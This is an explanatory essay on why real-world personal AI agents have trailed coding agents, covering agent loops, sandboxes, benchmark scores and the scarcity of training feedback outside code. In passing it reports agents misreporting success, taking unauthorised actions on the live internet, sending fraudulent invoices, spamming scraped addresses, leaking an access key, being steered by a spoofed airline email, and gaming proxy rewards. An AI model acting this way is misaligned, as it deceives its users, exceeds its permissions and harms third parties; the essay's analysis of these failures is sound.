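# Why AI agents acting in the real world have trailed coding agents

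## What these agents are and what code gives an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in a loop. It acts through software tools, reads the result and acts again. Coding agents read, write and run software, and they were among the first agents people used regularly. Personal agents book, buy, send, file and pay on someone's behalf. People have taken up personal agents far more slowly, even though the same system can often do both jobs. OpenAI's dots, for instance, arrange trips and also write code. A weak model therefore can't be the whole explanation, although developers can train models most easily on code.

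Personal agents have a short history. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic gave developers a public beta of computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025. It could order groceries, book reservations and buy event tickets in a browser under the user's supervision, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). That July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent that had its own computer and could do jobs such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. Always-on agents began appearing in September 2026. Meta released Muse to US adults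 on 8 September; it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI unveiled dots on 29 September for scheduling, travel, budgeting and programming, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Duet in October as a research preview for paying subscribers on a waitlist, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

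### The loop

A chatbot stops once it has answered. In an example from ABC News, a chatbot helps word a reply to an email, while an agent could in theory receive the email, work out an answer and send it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it plans, acts and observes in a repeating loop.

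A run begins when a person types an instruction. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, sends the model that instruction and a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, a single action such as running a command, clicking a button or sending a request to a service. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, called the observation, which might be the text of a file, an error message or a screenshot. The model reads the observation and makes the next tool call. This may repeat a few times or hundreds of times before the model writes a final report to the person and stops.

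The final report may be false, because the same model that chose the actions writes it and nothing in the loop forces it to be true. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the research up to August 2026, calls the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". The model has to pick a sensible next step, fill in the details of the call correctly, recognize when an observation is incomplete or hostile, keep track of what has already happened, and stop for the right reason.

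How well an agent manages depends partly on its tools. The most structured tool calls go through an API, a service's interface for other programs. Each call names an operation and its details, so the service can check who is calling, reject malformed requests, log the call and return a structured answer. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a simple banking agent with four tools, for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring, each with its own guardrails. Many services offer no such interface to outside agents, so personal agents fall back on computer use. The effect of a click then depends on which window is in front, what has finished loading and whether a pop-up covers the button.

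Coding agents have it easier because they work mostly in text and can write and run a tool when one is missing. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent as evidence that the interface can change how much the same model gets done. The designers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, tailored its search and editing commands to a language model.

### Sandboxes and open environments

A coding agent usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that the operator can reset and that cannot affect anything outside it. An open environment is a setting that the agent's operator does not control, such as a live website, someone else's inbox or a payment system. (Reid and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for agents that keep running on public infrastructure under no central authority.) Whether an environment is open does not depend on how rich it looks. Zhu and Cai point out that an endless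 computer-generated landscape can run inside a simulator that resets on command. One short API call, however, can reach a live bank.

Clicking the purchase button on a researcher's replica of a web shop changes a row in a database, and the next reset wipes that row. On the live shop, the same click charges a card, starts a shipment and leaves a record with a company that has its own rules about returns.

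A replica is still a good place to train and measure an agent, because nobody loses money and every attempt starts from the same state. But it leaves out other people, changing terms of service and the recovery of locked accounts, so Zhu and Cai warn against treating success there as proof of safe operation on live accounts. Test environments are also not always sealed. Zhu and Cai cite an August 2026 report in which Anthropic described pre-release models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet from third-party test environments that were either misconfigured or deliberately connected to the internet.

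### Rewards and verifiers

An agent learns much of its skill by trying tasks many times and having each attempt scored. One complete attempt is called an episode, and its score is called the reward. The training method adjusts the model to make the behavior that led to high rewards more likely. The verifier determines whether the task was done, and it can be a test suite, a database check, a second model acting as judge, or a person.

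OpenAI first trained Operator on examples, including demonstrations by human trainers, to read a screen and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach Operator to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

Training rewards are easiest to produce when a program can verify the work. Reid and colleagues call software "somewhat the exception rather than the rule" because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. They contrast it with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and with long-range planning, where no answer key exists and an early mistake damages every later step. A coding agent at work can also run the same kind of tests that were used to score it in training, read any failures and try again before anyone else looks at the result.

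### What a repository offers

A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Together with the tools and habits programmers have built around it, it gives an agent six things that a live website mostly doesn't, though all six are partial even in code.

- A copy to break. The agent works on its own copy of the project, and the operator can delete it and start afresh. The fresh start is only as good as the match in code revision, installed dependencies and tool versions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a paper from August, calls reproducibility in coding "conditional rather than absolute".
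- Error messages within seconds. A crash usually comes with the file and line at fault. A program that calculates the wrong tax runs without complaint.
- Tests, which are small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. They cover only some of the intended behaviour, and if the agent wrote the tests too, they can share its mistaken assumptions.
- A record of every change. Version control lists exactly which lines differ, and programmers call that listing a diff. A plausible diff can still bring in a security flaw on a path that no test touches.
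- A way back. A single command can restore the previous version of the code. It does not restore customer data that the faulty version overwrote, or recall the emails it sent.
- Review before release. A colleague can read the diff before any customer meets the change, provided the colleague understands it.

That condition may be getting harder to meet. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people who worked with coding agents got more accurate code at first but understood it less, and did no better when they had to extend it. They still preferred working with the agents. The study tested people who had built the code with an agent rather than people reviewing a colleague's diff, so it is only indirect evidence about review.

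Of the six, tests probably help an agent most. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on robots that shares its main title with the August one, argues that tests are a verifier independent of the model, and that this is why people can trust a software agent to keep trying. A robot has no such verifier by default, and its actions may be delayed, only partly observed or irreversible. If it shuts the oven with one ingredient still outside, nothing in the usual robot-control model flags the mistake. Similarly, if a booking agent buys seats for the wrong Tuesday, the airline's site still shows a confirmation page.

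Zhu and Cai call the general problem the "action–verification gap". There is stronger public evidence that agents are gaining new ways to act than that they reliably complete tasks, recover from errors or have their results independently checked. Zhu and Cai find the gap in coding too, where they say sandboxes, version control, test runs and human review narrow it but don't close it. Their review is deliberately selective and they did not measure the gap's size or growth, so it is best taken as an informed reading of the literature.

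### A bug and a cancelled flight

Suppose a web shop's checkout applies a discount code twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. Now suppose an airline cancels the evening flight of a family of four. One parent tells a personal agent to get them to their destination tomorrow, and the agent can use her email, calendar, airline login and card.

| Step | Task | What the agent can see | Who else is involved | When an error shows | Can anyone undo it? |
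| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the instruction | Bug | The complaint, with the wrong total and the right one | The developer | At the first test run | Yes, by starting again |
| | Flight | One sentence, plus whatever the inbox and calendar hold | Four travellers | When the parent reads the itinerary, if she does | Yes, nothing has happened yet |
| Look around | Bug | All the code, and the logs | Nobody | Within seconds | Nothing to undo |
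| | Flight | The seats and prices on the screen at that moment | The airline, and other stranded passengers after the same seats | When a seat turns out to be gone | Nothing to undo, but delay costs seats |
| Try a solution | Bug | The edited file and the output of running it | Nobody | Within seconds | Yes, by discarding the edit |
| | Flight | The booking form, up to the payment button | The airline | Often only after payment | Yes, until payment |
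| Commit to it | Bug | The diff and the test results | A reviewer, then customers | At review, or after release | The code yes; wrong charges need refunds |
| | Flight | A confirmation page | The airline and the card issuer | Hours later, perhaps at the airport | On the fare's terms, for a fee or not at all |
| Report | Bug | The failing case, now passing | The developer, who can rerun it | Within minutes, if a test covers it | Yes, by reopening the task |
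| | Flight | A confirmation email | The parent, who has to take it on trust or check with the airline | On the day of travel | Rarely in time |

The two tasks start out fairly alike, since reading and searching do little harm in either. They differ once the agent tries a solution. The coding agent can attempt a fix, watch it fail and try again, forty times if necessary, using only some computing time. The personal agent can fill in the form, but it can't practice the purchase before making it.

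The instructions also differ. A developer who gives the wrong total and the correct one has specified most of what they want. Zhu and Cai use "Handle my travel" as an example of an instruction that specifies very little. It sets no spending limit, names no acceptable airports, and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is all right and who may see the identity documents. The agent could ask the parent all this, but each question makes delegating less worthwhile.

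Some errors also look like success because the confirmation page doesn't show that anything is wrong. The agent might buy four new tickets while the airline is already moving the family to another flight, leaving them with eight seats, or it might misspell a child's name.

In an early test for mistakes of this sort, OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected everyday use, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took only minutes to reverse. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. None of the five seems likely to have set off an error message. The sample is small and the model is from January 2025, so the error rate is no guide to current agents.

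Booking the flight also depends on other parties. The parent has to be willing to hand over a credit card, and the airline may not want automated browsers on its site. If the agent buys the wrong tickets, the airline, the card issuer, the agent's maker and the parent may disagree about who pays. The inbox may hold passport scans, and strangers can send mail to it, so a message posing as the airline's rebooking desk could steer an agent that mistakes it for an instruction. A repository can contain hostile text too, but a coding agent's sandbox doesn't normally contain a family's credit card details.

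The distinction between coding and other work is not clear-cut. Changing a live database is coding work but can be as final as buying a plane ticket, while filling an online shopping basket is an errand that is easy to undo. Some errands also leave good evidence, such as a receipt or a booking that someone can check separately. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* suggests that coding agents could in theory connect to any software environment, so they might take over errands by writing scripts for them. That would help with clumsy screens and missing tools, but a purchase made by a script would be just as final as one made on the airline's own page.

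## How well agents perform outside code

Most tests of agents outside code run on replicas of services rather than the live versions. Agents improved very quickly on those tests in 2026, and in the closest comparisons their scores rose about as fast as coding scores. Much less evidence comes from live websites. Published scores also need careful reading, because two quite different numbers often appear under the same benchmark's name.

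### Operating a desktop

The standard test of computer use is OSWorld, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes as 369 tasks on real Ubuntu, Windows and macOS systems. The agent works in a virtual machine, and when it stops, a program checks the machine's final state. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced an updated edition with fixes to examples that users had reported as faulty.

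Humans score 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exceeded that in March 2026 with 75%, according to Future Humanism's *GPT-5.4 Just Outperformed Humans at Using a Computer* (2026). By August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system of any kind 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results. But the median task takes a person only about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than two applications.

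XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, has since built a much harder test. The lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a guide to an old reimbursement portal, find the right amounts in a disorganized set of receipts, match them to emails and bank charges, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. While the agent is working, it receives a new email that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent, and the agent should notice this and ask the user before submitting anything.

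OSWorld 2.0 tests agents in a sandbox. XLANG Lab hosts its own versions of 31 websites, including an inbox, a bank and a team chat, and a language model plays the user. The lab avoided live sites because their layouts change, they block bots, and their histories make a run impossible to reproduce. Personal agents face changing layouts and bot blocking in real use, so a good score on OSWorld 2.0 is not evidence that they can handle either.

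When the agent finishes, a program compares the state of the desktop and the websites with a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task. A model judges what a program can't, such as whether an email suits the occasion, and its judgments make up about 12% of the total score. The strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, so an agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly but never submits it could still score well.

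The much-quoted 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's table doesn't list a strict score beside it. Several other systems have both scores on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by one of the benchmark's research partners, and on Steel.dev, which collects published results.

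| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed | Where listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5, second-highest effort | 73.1% | 33.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI |

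Astra's partial score was 72.6%. The two runs with the closest partial scores finished 28% and 33% of the tasks, so my best guess is that Astra finished about a third.

The strict scores also aren't fully comparable over time. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, and that Anthropic changed both for the Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its highest effort, once at 44.3% and once at 31.4%, so its gain over Opus 4.8, which scored 20.6% in June, is either about 24 points or about 11. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the strict score, while Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score because it separates them better.

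The newest figure has the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, again as a partial score on offline tasks. The same table lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%, up from the 72.6% it scored on version 2.0 in September. About seven of the 17 points between Astra's September score and Fable 5.2's November score therefore seem to come from the change of test.

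The agents did worst on long tasks. In the June runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents failed more often because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task or guessed when they should have asked than because they had trouble clicking or typing. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some agents also caused damage, including one that uploaded a project containing a secret access key to a code-sharing site. XLANG Lab reports such side effects separately, so they don't lower the completion score.

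### Professional work

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that the best agent had completed 26.2% of the assignments on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. A team led from UC Berkeley built the test with more than 250 professionals. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, based on projects the contributors had already completed in their own work. An agent might have to calculate legal fees from a billing register, lay out a circuit board or find out why a payment service keeps failing.

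The agent gets up to five hours on a virtual machine with the professional software installed, and can use both the screen and the command line. Scripts compare its files with a reference solution it can't see. For outputs such as video clips, a model judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers. The published runs cover only the public tasks, about a tenth of the total.

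The system behind the "one in four" headline was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its score varies by edition, from 24.0% in a later version of the paper to 26.6% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 38.2% on that leaderboard. It completed 15.8% of the hardest group of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.5.

The current edition has 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the table in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, and a newer summary by Snorkel AI puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. (Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).)

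Part of the rise from a quarter of professional tasks to nearly half in five months comes from a change of tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 34.2% of the old edition and 42.6% of the new one, though GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 30% on both. The 11.6-point gain between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the old edition is a safer measure of progress. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on the old edition rather than 34.2% because it reports the average score with partial credit.

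Costs have fallen faster than scores have risen. GPT-5.5 completed 26.6% of the old edition's tasks in a run that cost an estimated $602. GPT-6 Luna, a later model, completed 25.0% in a run that cost $21, or about 14 cents a task.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a customer would accept the work. It consists of about 250 freelance projects from Upwork, an online marketplace, that take a professional hours or days. Human graders judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional produced. The agent submits its files to the graders instead of a client, so bad work does no harm.

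When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. A second freelancer would also fall short of the first on some projects, so the human level on this test is below 100% and the best agent trails people by less than 59 points.

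### Live websites

Agents can score very well on live sites when the task is to find something. WebVoyager tests them on popular websites, mostly by having them look up information, and a model usually judges whether they succeeded. gentic.news' *Agents that can actually drive your computer* lists a WebVoyager score of 97.1% for Surfer 2, an agent from the company H. But in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, Hale (2026) reported in September that agents still fell short. Both results can be right, because WebVoyager has been public since 2024 and uses a fixed list of sites, which gives developers plenty of opportunity to tune an agent to it.

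Looking up a fare is also much easier to test than buying a ticket. One OSWorld 2.0 task, which Steel.dev quotes, has the agent choose a suite at a Paris hotel, "stopping before the user enters personal information". The test runs on a copy of a booking site and ends just before the steps where a real traveller would pay. Neither that task nor WebVoyager's lookups measure how reliably an agent completes live bookings.

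### Coding scores for comparison

Coding scores are high as well, but they depend just as much on the choice of test. The best-known test is SWE-benchVerified, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a fix in a sandbox, and the project's tests score it. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 88.6%, according to gentic.news.

That number overstates how well coding agents perform. The problems and their solutions come from public repositories, so a model may have seen the solutions in training, and the projects' tests, like any tests, check only part of what the code should do. The best scores that Snorkel AI lists for two other benchmarks are much lower: 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which asks for changes across several files in open-source projects, and 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which uses senior-level engineering tasks.

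Sun and colleagues found a similar drop with a single agent. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but completed only 23.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt from the command line. The model and harness were the same, but the tasks in the second set were harder and took much longer.

Comparing raw scores across tests can be misleading because the tests differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's June 2026 results, which CodingFleet reprints, Claude Fable 5 scores 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. The higher OSWorld-Verified score doesn't mean that it operates a desktop better than it programs. Test makers aim for tasks that current agents fail, and when agents catch up, someone publishes a harder set. For example, agents saturated the simpler phone tasks in AndroidWorld,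 and its successor, MobileWorld, uses longer ones.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

One way to test this is to compare each score across two successive models. Point gains alone are misleading, because a model at 85% has only 15 points left to gain. The last column below shows the newer model's gain as a share of the points the older model was missing, so a rise from 80% to 90% would count as 50%. The scores are from Anthropic's November table, and the last column is calculated from them.

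| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Missing points recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 32.4% | 49.1% | 25% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 56.3% | 69.9% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 52.6% | 74.6% | 46% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 29% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial | Computer use | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
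| WANDR | Searching for information | 68.7% | 82.1% | 43% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 61.5% | 66.1% | 12% |

The two coding tests fall in the middle of the range. OpenAI's September table shows a similar mix for the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On the same measure, Astra's results on two coding tests were 33% recovered on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 5% on DeepSWE, compared with 28% on AutomationBench and 20% on OSWorld 2.0. The measure is rough because the last few tasks in a set may be much harder than the rest, but neither comparison shows coding improving faster than other kinds of work.

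Most of these tests can't settle the argument about open-ended work, however, because their makers chose tasks whose results a program could check. Sun and colleagues rejected proposals such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, but they would accept an assignment to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. A steep rise in scores on Agents' Last Exam therefore shows progress on verifiable work, even when the tasks come from law or architecture.

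The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because people judge the results. Its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a widening gap between coding agents and other agents. However, the most recent doubling comes from a single model, and the small gain on AA-Briefcase is evidence for a widening gap. Freelance projects also come with a brief and end in a finished file, so they are much better defined than a request like "Handle my travel".

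Some evidence suggests that agents are weaker in fields far from software. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 earned average partial scores of roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50–55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may partly be because training covers work close to coding far more thoroughly than specialist professions. But the tasks were not made equally hard across fields, and closeness to code does not obviously explain the high scores in agriculture. The current edition also has only two tasks in education and information combined.

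Coding skill can raise agents' scores on tasks outside coding. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to services, even though the benchmark is supposed to test work on the screen. Sun and colleagues also found that agents wrote scripts for jobs that professionals do in graphical software. With this approach, GPT-5.5 did well when a task had a structured interface underneath, but worse when a constraint appeared only on the screen, as often happens on the websites where personal agents have to work.

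## Why feedback is scarce outside code

Coding agents get feedback from error messages and test results while they work, and from rewards in training. Personal agents that run errands get little of either kind. Nothing may flag a wrong choice while the agent is working, and in training it can take too long and cost too much to find out whether the choice was wrong.

### While the agent works

In April 2026 three researchers at Agentic Labs published a case study of silent errors, *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* They built a fictional company inside Odoo, a business system that keeps a firm's sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records in one database. Then they gave a coding agent office work to do there.

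In one scenario, one customer wants 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another wants 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent has to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, buy as cheaply as possible and leave the list price unchanged. It has to find out how many chairs are in stock, decide who gets them, and buy or manufacture the rest in time. Every scenario combines at least two interdependent decisions with at least two constraints.

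The agent's only tool was a command line for writing and running scripts. It had the database password and rough examples of five record types, but no full documentation, so it had to explore. When it stopped, a hidden verifier compared the database with what a correct solution would leave. The verifier checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best plan, linked related records properly and followed the company's rulebook.

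In a first trial of ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second trial tested the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of rising difficulty, the hardest involving at least five decisions and five constraints. On medium scenarios, the agent found plans that worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest ones, its plans no longer met the constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more errors in its calls to Odoo, which lowered its scores.

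The agent made some odd mistakes. One rule allowed orders only from American suppliers, and each supplier's record listed its country. Instead of checking the country, the agent wrote a script that counted a supplier as American if its name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". In another scenario, it had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed the damp boards were in a fridge, found no fridge in the records and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. It also split up an employee's vacation although the rulebook required consecutive days. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

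The researchers argue that software alerts an agent to errors in its code but not to errors in its business decisions. If the agent misspells a field name or sends a malformed request, it gets an error message and can fix the problem. Odoo also rejects obviously invalid orders, but it accepts an order to a supplier in the wrong country. The researchers suspect that training on code makes this worse, because a model rewarded for working scripts may learn to treat a working script as a finished job. They didn't train any models, so this is conjecture.

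The study covers only 20 scenarios and one business system, and both models it tested date from 2025. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Odoo still wouldn't flag the ones they made.

A company could fix part of the problem itself. In the supplier case, the database already held the right answer, so a simple test could block any order to a supplier with the wrong country code. The agent would then get an error message, much as it does in code. But someone has to write a test for every rule, and many instructions are too vague to test. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, lists verification under incomplete feedback among the open problems. It also notes that a person's intent is not itself code, even if a program can store a written version of it. For the family with the cancelled flight, some of the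 facts that would reveal a double booking are in the airline's system, where neither the agent nor the parent can write a test.

The quality of feedback varies within software too. In *What's Easy Now?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, hypothesizes that in the long run a task will be easy for coding agents if it comes with accurate feedback and hard if it doesn't. His impression is that agents are already great at making programs faster when a good benchmark exists. He thinks they are worse at overall design, which engineers tend to judge by eye, and at programs that run many operations at once, whose bugs can corrupt data without any warning.

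### What a group of attempts teaches

Feedback during an episode helps with that episode, while reward changes the model itself. In group relative policy optimization, a training method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the model attempts the same task several times and a verifier scores each attempt. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

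The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If one attempt passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so the model learns a lot from its one success. If four attempts pass, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it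 to avoid dividing by zero.)

This makes it possible to work out how often a group is useful. If the model succeeds with probability p on each of G independent attempts, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The share of groups with at least one success and one failure is therefore 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Useful groups | Average number of attempts per useful group |
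| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

Larger groups don't solve this problem. With 64 attempts per group, 47% of groups are useful at a success rate of 1%, but each group requires eight times as many attempts. Partial credit helps more, because eight failed attempts can then earn different rewards depending on how far each one got. But someone has to decide which steps deserve credit, and the model may learn to earn that credit without finishing the task. Other training methods use different calculations, but none can identify the best of eight equally scored attempts from the scores alone.

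### What an episode costs

A 1% success rate is a nuisance when attempts are fast and thousands can run at once, but it makes training almost hopeless when attempts are slow and few can run together. As an illustration, suppose one task is checked by a test suite that runs in one minute, and a developer can run 2,000 copies at once. Another task is to get a refund from an online shop, and the money takes ten days to arrive. If training needs 1,000 useful groups, a model with a 1% success rate has to make about 104,000 attempts. The test suites would take 52 minutes. The refunds would require 104,000 purchases from real merchants and would take 28 years if the merchants allowed 100 open cases at a time. A model that succeeded half the time would need only about 8,000 attempts, which would take four minutes of testing or a little over two years of refunds.

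With enough money the developer could open more refund cases at once, but that wouldn't shorten the ten-day wait. Training usually happens in rounds, in which the model makes a batch of attempts, learns from the rewards and tries again. Over a hundred rounds, waiting for results alone would take 100 minutes with the test suite and 1,000 days with the refunds. The developer could instead reward an earlier sign of success, such as an email in which the merchant agrees to pay. The agent would then learn to obtain such emails, but some of the refunds might never arrive.

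Real businesses run by agents give some idea of the actual costs. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours the agents used about $2,800 of computing, spent another $360 and earned nothing. One agent sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, which the researchers voided. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and spammed them. If this had been a training group with revenue as the reward, all seven episodes would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing.

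Using profit as the reward would have given the episodes different scores, but it might have taught a bad lesson. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 on 30 November 2026 and that all 15 lost money, $2,742 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little, but it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, but it advertised heavily and lost an average of $203 per business. Training on three-day profits would therefore have favored Astra's inactivity. Fable's advertising might pay off over a year, but measuring that would require year-long episodes.

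The 15 businesses together made one sale for every 96 hours of trading. Clicks on advertisements are much more frequent. According to Faisal, 1.7% of Fable's clicks led to a purchase, which implies roughly 650 clicks for its 11 sales. But a model rewarded for clicks would learn to write advertisements that people click, whether or not anyone wanted the product.

Agents under test have also reached outside systems without authorization, which is another reason not to train them on live services.

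### Simulated shops and customers

The main remedy is to build simulated websites, companies and customers for the agent to practice with. A refund that normally takes ten days can settle in a moment, and thousands of copies of the simulation can run at once. Developers can check the simulated merchant's records to see whether the money moved. If the model almost never succeeds, they can also simplify the task until it succeeds about half the time, when nearly every group of attempts is useful for training, and then make it harder again.

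The Agentic Labs researchers chose Odoo for similar reasons. It is free to host and easy to run in many sandboxed copies, and its database is open to inspection. They used their fictional company only for testing, but the same verifier could also produce rewards for training.

Full access to the simulated world is a problem if the agent comes to depend on it. Gao and colleagues point out that some robot systems check their work against the simulator's internal record of contact forces and collisions, which a real robot doesn't have. Their own system uses only images, the robot's sense of its own position and the output of its tools. Similarly, a developer can safely use a simulated shop's financial records to score an agent, but the agent has to learn to work without them.

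*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a test from the AI safety startup Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

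The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000–6,000 messages.

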